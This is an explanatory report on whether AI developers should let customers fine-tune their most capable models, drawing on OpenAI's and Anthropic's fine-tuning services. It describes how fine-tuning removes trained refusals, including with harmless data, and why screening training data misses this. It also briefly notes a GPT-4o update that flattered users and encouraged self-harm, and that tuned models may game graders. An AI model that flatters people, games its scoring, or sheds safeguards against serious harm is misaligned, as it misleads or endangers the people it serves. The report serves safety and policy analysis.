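# Whether AI developers should let customers fine-tune their most capable models

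## What fine-tuning access gives customers and what it costs the developer

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do a good deal of fine-tuning before they release a model, and several have also sold it as a service. A business uploads examples of its own work, and the provider's servers produce a private version of the model that is better suited to that work. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have each had to decide which models to offer for fine-tuning, and to whom. The choice is hardest for frontier models, which are among the most capable available at the time, because fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards that keep a model from helping with serious harm. These include trained refusals, filters,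 monitoring and account checks.

### Where a model's refusals come from

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn input text into output text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer runs the model over enormous amounts of text while software adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including harmful text.

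Developers add refusals later, through their own fine-tuning. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to train the model on harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. The model also learns to associate refusal with harmless wording in those requests, so it then refuses innocent questions that share the wording.

Refusals of this kind may be easy to train away because they hardly vary. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) points out that the model apologises and says it cannot help, whatever the request. Training a model to give nearly the same output for a huge range of inputs is easy, and the paper hypothesises that later training overwrites the result just as easily. Its experiments used small open-weight models, so the explanation is less certain for frontier models. OpenAI has moved some of its safety training away from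 flat refusal. Its 2025 paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* proposes rewarding the most helpful answer that stays within the company's safety policy. But this behaviour is also stored in the model's weights, so fine-tuning can change it too.

Filters, monitoring and account checks are software and procedures separate from the model, so fine-tuning leaves them in place as long as the developer still runs the model.

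### Teaching a model a firm's own categories

Suppose an insurer sorts its incoming post into thirty categories, using codes that only its staff know. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs, so the insurer gathers letters that its clerks have already sorted and pairs each with the right code. For each letter, the training program calculates the probability that the model gives the right code, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. It does this by lowering −log p(y | x), where x is the letter and y the code. This quantity is large when the probability is small and falls to zero as the probability approaches one. After training on enough letters, the insurer can send the model a letter without explaining the codes and get the right one back most of the time.

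Fine-tuning can require little data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is now closing, lists classification among the best uses of the method. It sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The customer should keep some examples out of training, because only those can show whether the tuning worked.

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on scores for its own answers, so it needs no example answers to copy. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a repeated loop in which the model generates several answers to each prompt, a grader that the customer has defined scores each one, and training shifts the model's weights towards the high scorers. The insurer's grader could be a few lines of code that award 1 for the right category and 0 for anything else. It could also give half the marks for the category and half for the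 explanation, with a second AI model marking the explanation. OpenAI recommends the method for harder work, such as diagnosis from a medical history or finding the relevant passages in case law.

Reinforcement fine-tuning has limits that supervised fine-tuning lacks. If the model never gets a task right, there is no good answer to reinforce, so the insurer would first have to explain its codes in the prompt or train the model on letters that are already sorted. Lucky guesses are also a problem. With three categories, a blind guess is right a third of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning accompanied it, so OpenAI suggests splitting broad categories into narrower ones. The model may also find ways to score well with the grader without being right.

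### What prompting and retrieval can do instead

A customer can get much of this without changing the weights, by using prompting or retrieval. Prompting means putting instructions and perhaps a few examples in the request. In retrieval, a search system finds relevant documents when a question is asked and adds them to the prompt. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that answers employees' questions about their health insurance, such as whether it covers glasses, by looking up the plan documents.

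OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* compares fine-tuning to attending classes before an exam, and retrieval to having the textbook on the desk during it. Retrieval suits facts that change or that the model never learned, while fine-tuning suits tasks the model must do the same way every time. The insurer could try either, or list its thirty codes in the prompt and see how well that works.

Prompting and retrieval may get a customer quite far without fine-tuning. OpenAI reports that many of its largest customer deployments used only these two methods. In one example from its guide, though, fine-tuning clearly did better. The task was to correct errors in Icelandic sentences, scored out of 100 for closeness to the right text. GPT-4 scored 62 with instructions alone, 70 with three examples in the prompt, and 87 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 78 with the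 same training, beating the untuned GPT-4. Adding retrieval to the tuned GPT-4 lowered its score by four points. These models date from 2023, and the gap on a current model could be much smaller.

Much of the commercial appeal is that, as the GPT-3.5 result shows, a tuned small model can sometimes do one job as well as a large one, for less money and with less delay. OpenAI's *Model optimization* adds that a customer can train on far more examples than would fit in a single prompt, and can then send shorter prompts, which cost less and get faster responses. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that in a demonstration with GPT-4.1, accuracy rose from 70–80% to 88–95%, prompts shrank from 800–1,200 tokens (word fragments) to 200–400, and running costs fell to 50–70% of the original. Microsoft sells the service and gives only ranges, so these figures are a better guide to what customers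 hope for than to what they get.

Customers have to weigh the savings against the price of the training run and an hourly charge for hosting the custom model. Reinforcement runs can become so expensive that Microsoft's service automatically pauses a job once it has cost $5,000, according to the company's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. Poor training data also makes the model worse, and a customer who never measured the original model's performance may not notice.

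### Who holds the weights

So far the insurer has been using hosted fine-tuning, which runs on the provider's servers, so the customer supplies data but never holds the weights. The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and, with the right hardware, fine-tune. Hosted fine-tuning is easier for beginners because the provider supplies the computers and the training code. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) judged tuning downloadable models to be more flexible and generally more powerful. With an open-weight model, the insurer can also keep sensitive letters on its own machines, and no provider can retire the model, whereas a model tuned on OpenAI's service lasts only until OpenAI withdraws the base model.

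For safety the difference is mostly one of control, and a host has several points at which to use it.

Before training, a host can check who the customer is and screen the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for the GPT-4 generation of models, describes an automatic scan for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm material, which fails the job if it finds too much. After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and blocks deployment if too many replies are harmful. OpenAI runs a similar test in 13 categories, each with its own pass mark. Once the model is in use, the host can watch for misuse, block accounts, and patch or withdraw the model.

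Neither Microsoft's list nor OpenAI's has a category for biological weapons or hacking, although OpenAI's category for advice on illicit acts might catch some of this. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A tuned model could pass every test for hate and self-harm even if it had lost the refusals that matter most for a frontier model.

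The publisher of an open-weight model can do none of this to other people's copies. It can test the model before release, and websites that host downloads can delete harmful variants, but copies already on private machines stay there. Users can also switch off any filters that came with the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

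Control matters because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer doesn't intend it to. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) measured this effect in small open-weight models after training on harmless data. Stanford HAI had already described the hazard to policymakers in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). A model's risk therefore depends on whether people outside the developer can fine-tune it, as well as on what it can do as shipped.

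### The options

A developer that keeps its weights private can choose among four policies for each model:

1. Offer no fine-tuning. Customers make do with prompting and retrieval.
2. Offer it for weaker models only, and keep the most capable one as it is.
3. Offer it through vetted access, that is, only to customers or researchers whom the provider has checked and approved.
4. Offer it self-serve, to any paying customer without individual approval.

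The idea of vetted access predates most of these services. *Structured access* (2022) proposed that developers keep models on their own servers and either grant access only to people unlikely to misuse them or give different kinds of user different levels of access. In practice, a model labelled as fine-tunable may not be open to every customer. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as their example of a model that users can fine-tune through its developer's programming interface, but Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 by invitation only.

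The developer can also avoid the choice by preparing special versions itself, for instance one that answers security researchers' questions more freely, and supplying them to approved customers. Customers get different behaviour, and the developer decides exactly what changes. This works best when many customers want the same change, so it would do little for the insurer, whose codes are of no use to anyone else.

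### What weighs on each side

Besides gains in accuracy, cost and speed, fine-tuning access gives customers independence. They can fit the model to a minor language or an odd in-house format without persuading the developer that the work is worth doing. Access also helps outside researchers. Casper and colleagues note that several studies exposing how tampering defeats safeguards used hosted fine-tuning services, so closing a service also removes a way to find its flaws. Any restriction also affects everyone who had a good use in mind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concedes that measures against misuse are often costly and hold back beneficial uses.

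Fine-tuning access also lets customers deliberately train away a model's refusals so they can misuse the capabilities those refusals block. How much this adds to the danger depends partly on the marginal risk, which is the risk beyond what people can already do with other available tools. Customers can also weaken refusals by accident, which is probably more common, since most have no wish to weaken anything. For example, an insurer that fine-tuned a model to sort letters might put it behind a public chat window without knowing that it now answers questions the original would have declined. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. The insurer is now a downstream modifier, a company that has changed a model made by someone else, and it may have neither the tests nor the staff to find out what it changed.

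Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities require which safeguards before deployment. Testing the original model against this framework does not test the versions that customers fine-tune. Each training run produces a new model whose refusals need checking, so a developer with ten thousand fine-tuning customers has at least ten thousand models to check. The developer pays for most of this work. OpenAI bills reinforcement fine-tuning only for time in the core training loop, not for checking the data or running the safety tests, and Microsoft does not charge for a training run if the resulting model fails its safety evaluation.

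## OpenAI opens fine-tuning, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o

Between August 2023 and August 2024, OpenAI expanded the fine-tuning service that it is now closing. It first let every developer fine-tune its second-best model, then took applications to fine-tune a stronger one, and finally let any paying customer fine-tune its best. Customers could already fine-tune the older GPT-3 models, but over that year the models they could fine-tune without OpenAI's approval became more capable.

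### GPT-3.5 Turbo, August 2023

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to all developers on 22 August 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023). GPT-3.5 Turbo was the cheaper and weaker of the company's two main models. All developers had been able to use GPT-4 since July, but they could not fine-tune it. OpenAI promised in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* that GPT-4 fine-tuning would follow in the autumn.

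OpenAI said that customers in a private trial had got the model to follow instructions better (always answering in German, for instance), keep to a format and match a brand's tone. It also said that a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo could match or beat ordinary GPT-4 on some narrow tasks, but it did not name the tasks or give scores. Early testers had also shortened their prompts by up to 90%.

A customer who cut its prompts by 90% would have saved only about a fifth on input, because input to a tuned model cost $0.012 per thousand tokens, eight times the ordinary GPT-3.5 rate. Output also cost eight times as much. Tuning did save money for anyone who would otherwise have needed GPT-4, which cost $0.03 per thousand input tokens. In November OpenAI cut the price of tuned models to three times the ordinary rate.

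OpenAI passed customers' training data through its standard moderation filter and a second filter that used GPT-4, with the stated aim of preserving the original model's safety features. It did not mention testing the fine-tuned model, which is a serious gap if harmless data can also weaken refusals.

### GPT-4 by application, November 2023

OpenAI delivered less in autumn 2023 than it had promised. At its developer conference on 6 November, it announced an "experimental access program" for GPT-4 tuning. Only developers already tuning GPT-3.5 would get the option to apply, as "quality and safety" improved. OpenAI said in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) that achieving a meaningful improvement through tuning took more work with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. It did not say what the safety problems were or name any checks it would run.

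GPT-4 was no longer OpenAI's best model by then. On the same day, the company released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which was more capable and cheaper, to all paying developers. Safety may not have been the reason OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for the new model right away. Alistair Pullen, who runs the coding start-up Cosine, recalled in the Latent Space podcast interview *Is finetuning GPT4o worth it?* that OpenAI usually took a while to make a new model tunable at that time.

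Pullen also described how Cosine got access. The company asked to tune GPT-4 Turbo as soon as the model came out. While it waited, it tried tuning the original GPT-4, which could take in too little code at once. OpenAI eventually admitted Cosine to the experimental programme and helped it set up the training. Pullen already had a contact at OpenAI through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, whose companies could message the lab directly. One customer's memory is weak evidence, but it suggests that an ambitious project and a friendly contact helped. It is unclear what, if anything, OpenAI checked about the risk.

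### The custom models programme

The November announcement also included a programme for organisations with very large private datasets, at least billions of tokens. OpenAI's researchers would change every step of the training for each organisation, which would have exclusive use of its model. OpenAI warned that places would be very limited and expensive.

On 4 April 2024, OpenAI added a middle option to this programme, assisted fine-tuning, in which its staff helped customers use training methods that the ordinary service did not offer (*Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*, 2024). Self-serve customers were still fine-tuning GPT-3.5, and thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on it. OpenAI predicted that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models.

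OpenAI did not mention any safety checks in April either. The omission matters less for custom projects, because the company's own staff do the training. They know the customer, can look at the data, and decide what changes in the model. This allows closer supervision than an automated filter can provide, but it takes weeks of skilled work per customer and could never have served thousands.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, also put GPT-4 fine-tuning into public preview alongside a software release dated May 2024, according to its *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*.

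### GPT-4o for every paying customer, August 2024

On 20 August 2024, OpenAI dropped the application step and opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to developers on every paid plan, at $25 per million training tokens, with a million free tokens a day for the first month (OpenAI, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT-4o*, 2024). The tunable version of GPT-4o was two weeks old. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-4o fine tuning* (2024) called GPT-4o the company's best model, so customers could now tune the strongest model OpenAI sold.

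This time OpenAI did describe checks on the finished models, saying that it continuously ran automated safety tests on them and monitored how customers used them. It repeated this in *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024), which announced training on images that October. By then, six weeks after GPT-4o fine-tuning launched, hundreds of thousands of developers had customised OpenAI's models with text.

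### What customers gained

Nearly all the evidence of benefits comes from OpenAI, which was selling the service, or from customers with products of their own to promote.

The job site Indeed tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain to job seekers why a vacancy might suit them. The tuned model needed 80% fewer tokens in each prompt, and Indeed went from under a million messages a month to roughly 20 million. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, spent several weeks with OpenAI tuning GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. OpenAI reported a 35% improvement in the quality of conversation summaries, 33% better accuracy in recognising what callers wanted, and a rise in satisfaction from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5, but did not explain who gave the ratings.

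Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, went furthest. It had found ordinary fine-tuning and retrieval inadequate for researching case law. OpenAI then trained a version of GPT-4 on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, starting with Delaware cases and then adding the rest of US case law. Lawyers at 10 of the largest law firms compared its answers with GPT-4's side by side and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time.

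Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg told OpenAI, in *Harvey*, that the lawyers usually chose the custom model's answer because it was longer and more complete. They may well have been right to, but their preference doesn't measure accuracy. OpenAI also claimed an 83% increase in factual responses but did not explain how it counted them. OpenAI had also invested in Harvey, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI expands fine-tuning offering and believes in custom AI models for businesses*.

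General models then improved quickly. In *Expanding Harvey's Model Offerings*, Harvey (2025) reported that seven of them, once adapted to its platform, beat the system it had first tested on its legal benchmark less than a year earlier. Harvey did not say whether that system included the case-law model. According to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), scores on the same benchmark for models without Harvey's additions rose from 60% in GPT-4o's generation to 90% in GPT-5's. A law firm could have got much of the improvement by waiting. Harvey still sees a use for custom training, since it now trains an open-weight model for long legal tasks.

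OpenAI cited two benchmark records when it launched GPT-4o fine-tuning. The first came from Cosine, whose assistant, Genie, solved 43.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real faults in existing software, and 30.08% of the full SWE-bench, where the previous best was 19.27%. Cosine's *Technical Report* describes training on billions of tokens that record how engineers work through a task, far more data than a few dozen examples. At OpenAI's list price, each billion tokens would cost $25,000.

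Genie also runs its tuned model in a loop that plans, searches the code, writes changes and runs them, and Cosine did not report how untuned GPT-4o would do in the same loop. Genie did not appear on the official leaderboard. The organisers had begun to require a record of each system's working, and Cosine refused to provide one because it would reveal its method. Cosine did publish Genie's final outputs so that others could check them.

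The second record was better documented. Distyl, a consultancy, came first with 71.83% on BIRD, a test of turning plain-language questions into database queries. *The Death of Schema Linking?* (Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) explains that Distyl fine-tuned GPT-4o on 500 examples and that the benchmark's team then scored the system. The runner-up, at 70.37%, used a 34-billion-parameter open-weight model from IBM.

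Distyl's own experiments on a smaller sample give some idea of what tuning contributed. The full system in the table adds further context to each question, generates several answers to choose from, and corrects errors.

| Model | Correct on its own | Correct in Distyl's full system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tuned | 59.18% | 67.35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, untuned | 57.82% | 60.54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, untuned | 53.74% | 59.18% |

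The percentages are consistent with a sample of 147 questions. If that is the sample size, tuned GPT-4o beat untuned Gemini by two questions on its own and by ten in the full system. Maamari and colleagues give no figure for untuned GPT-4o in the full system, the number a prospective customer would most want. The comparison also favours the tuned model a little, because Distyl chose the training examples by looking at mistakes on the question set it drew the sample from.

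The October examples show the effect of tuning more clearly because they compare GPT-4o before and after it. Automat, which automates office work, trained the model on screenshots to find buttons and menus, and its software's success rate rose from 16.60% to 61.67%. The delivery company Grab tuned the model on 100 street images, which improved lane counting by 20% and the locating of speed-limit signs by 13%. OpenAI picked these partners and did not say how many test cases they used. In the same post, it admitted that tuning on text alone often falls short of the improvement customers expect.

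Fine-tuning probably helped many customers, and a few of them a lot, but the published figures are too selective to show how much it helped a typical customer.

### The Stanford argument

On 8 January 2024, two months after OpenAI announced the GPT-4 access programme, Stanford HAI published its policy brief on fine-tuning. In it, researchers challenged the distinction policymakers were then drawing between open models and closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps. They argued that if customers can fine-tune a closed model, its risks are much closer to those of an open model than the word "closed" suggests.

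Researchers tested a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and an open-weight one, Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data removed most of both models' refusals, at negligible cost. Screening the data for harmful content did not reliably prevent this, and fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the refusals, though less. Other researchers found that fine-tuning could weaken GPT-4's safeguards too.

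The brief was especially awkward for OpenAI. According to Stanford HAI, the company had argued in regulatory debates that models such as GPT-3.5 are not high-risk if the provider forbids dangerous uses, assesses misuse and takes reasonable precautions. Trained refusals were among the main precautions, but OpenAI was selling a fine-tuning service that could remove them.

The researchers have a strong case on refusals. Their larger claim, that closed models that customers can fine-tune carry "the same risks" as open ones, is weaker, because a host keeps controls that the publisher of a downloadable model gives up. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a current guide for developers, describes blocking individual users and holding back a reply while further checks run. These measures work even if the model has stopped refusing.

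But they only work if the host notices misuse. Hundreds of thousands of developers are tuning models, so most of the monitoring has to be automatic, and OpenAI gave no figures in its launch announcements for how much misuse its monitoring caught. The researchers accepted that closed models might allow better protection in future, but pointed out that this could mean companies inspecting all their customers' data.

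The comparison also depends on capability. If a closed model is much stronger than anything available to download, removing its refusals exposes abilities that no open model offers, and the hosted service could add more risk than another open release would. In August 2024 the gap was probably modest. Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model in Distyl's experiments, was not far behind tuned GPT-4o at writing database queries. That test is narrow and provides little evidence about dangerous knowledge, but the result is consistent with the view that allowing customers to fine-tune GPT-4o added limited risk.

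### What OpenAI changed

In August 2023, the only safety measure OpenAI described was filtering the training data. By August 2024, it was also testing the tuned models and monitoring their use, which partly addresses the weakness that the Stanford researchers had identified in screening data alone.

According to OpenAI's current guide to supervised fine-tuning, when a tuned model fails the 13-category test, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which categories it failed, so that the customer can fix the training data and try again. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations. This is close to the warning the Stanford researchers wanted companies to give, but the advice doesn't mention that tuning may have removed safeguards.

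It is unclear whether the research prompted any of this. OpenAI did not mention the research in the GPT-4o announcement or the guide, and the guide gives no start date for the 13-category test. OpenAI also had reason enough to add checks without the research, because it was about to open its best model to everyone.

The checks also caused problems for legitimate customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that the company had rejected clean data as an "unsafe training file" without explaining why. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a new model had failed even though it was trained with the same settings on a dataset that had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had since shipped a fix. Both complaints concern models later than GPT-4o, and two forum threads can't establish how common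 the problem was. But a developer that wants stricter checks has to expect more of these errors.

### From applications to general access

OpenAI had made access to GPT-4 fine-tuning depend on progress in quality and safety. Nine months later, it let every paying customer fine-tune a newer, better model. This suggests that it now considered the remaining risk acceptable, given its tests and monitoring, and no longer saw a need to approve customers individually.

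The change may be weaker evidence about risk than it seems, because risk was not OpenAI's only reason for requiring applications. Tuning GPT-4 did not yet work very well, which could reasonably have kept it in a small trial whatever OpenAI thought of the dangers. If quality was the main obstacle, removing the application step mostly shows that tuning had improved. Customers were also requesting GPT-4o tuning more than almost any other feature, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to accept some risk.

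OpenAI said at launch that it tested fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, but it published no results. Outsiders could not tell how many models failed or how much the ones that passed had changed, so general access is not evidence that tuned versions still refused the requests that GPT-4o refused. The decision to open access also applied only to a model with GPT-4o's abilities, and for GPT-5, OpenAI went back to choosing who could fine-tune it.

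## Anthropic offers fine-tuning of one small model

Anthropic announced on 10 July 2024 that customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its Claude 3 family. It did not offer fine-tuning for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its most capable model at the time. Six weeks later, OpenAI let every paying customer fine-tune GPT-4o. Anthropic has released many stronger models since then, but has not publicly offered fine-tuning for any of them.

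### The offer

Customers fine-tuned Haiku on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that runs models from several companies. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes a preview offered only in Oregon, and customers had to ask Amazon for access. Fine-tuning became generally available on 1 November 2024, still only in Oregon.

Amazon Bedrock hosted the service, which used supervised fine-tuning. Bedrock made a private copy of Haiku for each customer and trained it on 32 to 10,000 text examples, according to Amazon Web Services' launch post, *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*. Customers then had to buy reserved computing capacity to use the tuned model, so the service suited firms with steady, heavy traffic.

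From early 2024, customers could also work privately with a team of AWS specialists to tune Claude models on their own data. In the Amazon help forum thread *can you finetune any of the claude models from anthropic*, someone quotes AWS's promise that its experts would help customers define the task and decide how to measure success. AWS did not specify which Claude models this covered.

Anthropic was already replacing Claude 3 Haiku when general access to fine-tuning began. The version number of the next model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is dated 22 October 2024. *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* describes a related service, distillation, for which Anthropic still chose the older Haiku. Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, in this case Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Customers could get close to Sonnet's accuracy on a specific task, but only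 Haiku's weights changed.

Anthropic demonstrated fine-tuning on a moderation task, in which Haiku had to spot insults, threats and explicit content in forum comments. Tuning raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6% and cut the tokens per query by 85%. SK Telecom, which had also tuned GPT-4 with OpenAI, reported a 73% increase in positive feedback on responses to its support staff or customers, but did not say what it was comparing the tuned Claude with.

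### Availability in late 2026

Customers can no longer tune Haiku. AWS stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for it on 10 March 2026 and retired the model in Oregon on 10 September, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. A company that tuned Haiku as soon as the service became generally available could use its tuned model for about 22 months, while one that tuned it just before the March cut-off could use it for six. After retirement, AWS allows access only to customers with a private arrangement with the model's provider.

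No other Claude model has taken Haiku's place. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, which lists the models that customers can tune, still included no Claude model except Haiku in July 2026, four months after new training had stopped. Amazon had meanwhile extended its newer reinforcement fine-tuning service, but the launch announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) covered two open-weight models, one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer Qwen, and no Claude model.

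Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning on its own platform either. In its *Glossary* for developers, it tells interested customers to ask their Anthropic contact. A large customer may therefore be able to negotiate a private agreement to tune a later Claude model, but Anthropic does not say there whether anyone has done so, which models might qualify or what it would check first.

Anthropic does not explain in the glossary why it doesn't offer the service. It warns that fine-tuning requires careful thought about the training data and the effects on a model's performance and biases, but it presents this as general advice, not as the reason for its decision. The decision is therefore weak evidence about the risk of tuning stronger models.

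### What the companies said about safety

Anthropic's only claim about safeguards when it launched the preview was that its fine-tuning technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs". Anthropic did not describe the technique in the announcement or report how often tuned models refused harmful requests.

That claim needed evidence, because Stanford HAI had warned six months earlier that even harmless training data could weaken refusals. Anthropic may have found a way to prevent this, for example by mixing safety examples into each customer's data, but nobody could tell from the announcement.

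In its launch post, Amazon assured customers that their data would stay in their own secure AWS environment and that nobody else could use their copy of the model. These are good protections for an insurer with confidential letters, but they do nothing to stop a customer from misusing its own tuned model, and the privacy of each copy could make misuse harder to notice.

### A small model beats a larger one

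*Best practices and lessons for fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku* (2024), an article by Amazon's engineers preserved by HKU SPACE AI Hub, presents the best-documented case for tuning Haiku. The engineers trained Haiku on 10,000 examples, the most that Bedrock allowed, from TAT-QA, a set of questions about tables and text from financial reports. They tested it on 3,572 others.

The engineers scored each answer by comparing its words with those of a reference answer. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that match the reference. Recall is the share of words in the reference that the model's answer includes. The F1 score combines them:

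F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, tuned | 91.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, untuned | 83.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, untuned | 76.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, untuned | 73.2% |

The engineers reported that tuned Haiku scored 24.6% higher than untuned Haiku and 9.9% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are relative gains, equal to 18.0 and 8.2 percentage points.

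Part of this gain probably comes from a change of style. One question was how a company had adopted Topic 606, an accounting rule, and the reference answer was "the modified retrospective method". Untuned Haiku put the same four words at the end of a correct 16-word sentence. Its recall was perfect, but its precision was only 4/16, so its F1 score was 40%. Tuned Haiku gave only the four words and scored 100%. Across one portion of the test, tuning cut the average answer from 34 tokens to 22. Prompting for the shortest possible answer might have closed some of the gap without tuning.

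The test may also have been easier for the tuned model than it looks. The engineers mention 893 test questions with tables in HTML format. The full test had 3,572 items, four times as many, so it probably consisted of 893 questions with each table in four formats. The engineers say they drew the test items at random from what remained after picking the training examples. If so, Haiku could have seen some of the test questions during training, with the table in a different format. But 3,572 is also the size of the dataset's official test set, and if they used that instead, this problem may not arise.

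Even if the whole gain is real, it shows that a tuned small model can beat an untuned larger one at a task for which thousands of examples are available. Customers could not tune Sonnet, so the result does not show what a tuned Sonnet would have scored. The engineers expected tuning to work well for a fixed format, a tone of voice or sorting support tickets. They thought it was unlikely to teach a broader skill, such as making a model better at writing contracts by training it to summarise them. They thought it was just as unlikely to work for adding new facts for general use.

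AWS did try to teach Haiku facts in its launch demonstration, using questions and answers about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tuned Haiku correctly answered that Sonnet was available on Bedrock, but its answer also included "You can demonstrate exceptional capabilities", apparently confusing the user with Sonnet.

### The case for tuning only weaker models

Much of the value of fine-tuning comes from work like comment moderation, where a company makes the same kind of decision millions of times and a small model's lower cost and faster replies matter most. Customers who can tune only a small model therefore still get a good part of the benefit.

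Offering only a small model also limits the damage if tuning removes the model's refusals. The damage then depends on what the model can do without them, and some of Anthropic's recent tests give some idea of this. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests of hacking ability in which Anthropic switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. A pre-release version of Claude Haiku 5.5, the latest small model, completed 3.3% of a set of multi-stage cyber operations. The mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1% and the larger Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%. If customers could tune these models and removed their refusals, Opus would be far more useful to a hacker than Haiku.

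The gap also appeared in tests for weapons risk. Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, posed only a limited risk of helping people produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* explains that the company therefore released it under a less restrictive safety standard than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. A mistake in the checks on tuned models would matter less for a model like this.

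Weak models can still do harm. Fraud and harassment need little expertise, and a cheap, fast model is well suited to sending a million messages. But a fraudster could also download an open-weight model, so a hosted small model probably adds only modest risk, especially if the host watches for abuse.

### Who loses out, and when the rule fails

Some customers need the strongest model. A small model can learn an insurer's codes from examples, but learning to solve hard software or legal problems is much harder. Reinforcement fine-tuning needs some successful attempts to learn from, so it can improve a large model that succeeds at a task once in ten tries, but not a small one that always fails. A ban on tuning the best models therefore does the most harm to ambitious projects, including medical and scientific ones.

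Small models also improve quickly. AWS's *Claude 4.5 Haiku by Anthropic now in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) says that Haiku 4.5 matched Claude Sonnet 4 in coding, computer use and agent tasks. The dates in their version numbers are less than five months apart. A year later, Haiku 5.5 beat the larger Sonnet 5 on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, although it remained well behind the other Claude 5.5 models. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 stricter cybersecurity safeguards than Haiku 4.5 had. Anthropic tightened them because the new model could do more, even though it was still the smallest in its family.

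Some of Haiku 5.5's protection against misuse also comes from training that fine-tuning might undo. In coding tests without most of Anthropic's additional production safeguards, Haiku 4.5 had turned down 66.6% of malicious requests, while Haiku 5.5 turned down 84.3%.

A developer could avoid this problem by letting customers tune only an old model, but old models soon lose their appeal. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, writes that Haiku 4.5 was "very much showing its age" after less than a year. Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much per token for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* recommends the new model, untuned, for classification, extraction and routing, much the same jobs companies once tuned Claude 3 Haiku to do. Many of those companies may now get better results from the newer model with a good prompt. If the tunable model falls too far behind,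 the offer helps hardly anyone, and customers who still need tuning have more reason to go elsewhere.

### Rank and a fixed capability test

A rule such as "customers may tune only our smallest model" will therefore have to cover newer models from time to time to stay useful. On its own, the rule can only delay the danger. Suppose a developer's best model reaches a dangerous level of some ability at time *t*, and its small models trail the best by a lag *L*. Under a rule based on rank alone, customers could tune a model with that ability from time *t* + *L*, because it would still be the weakest on sale.

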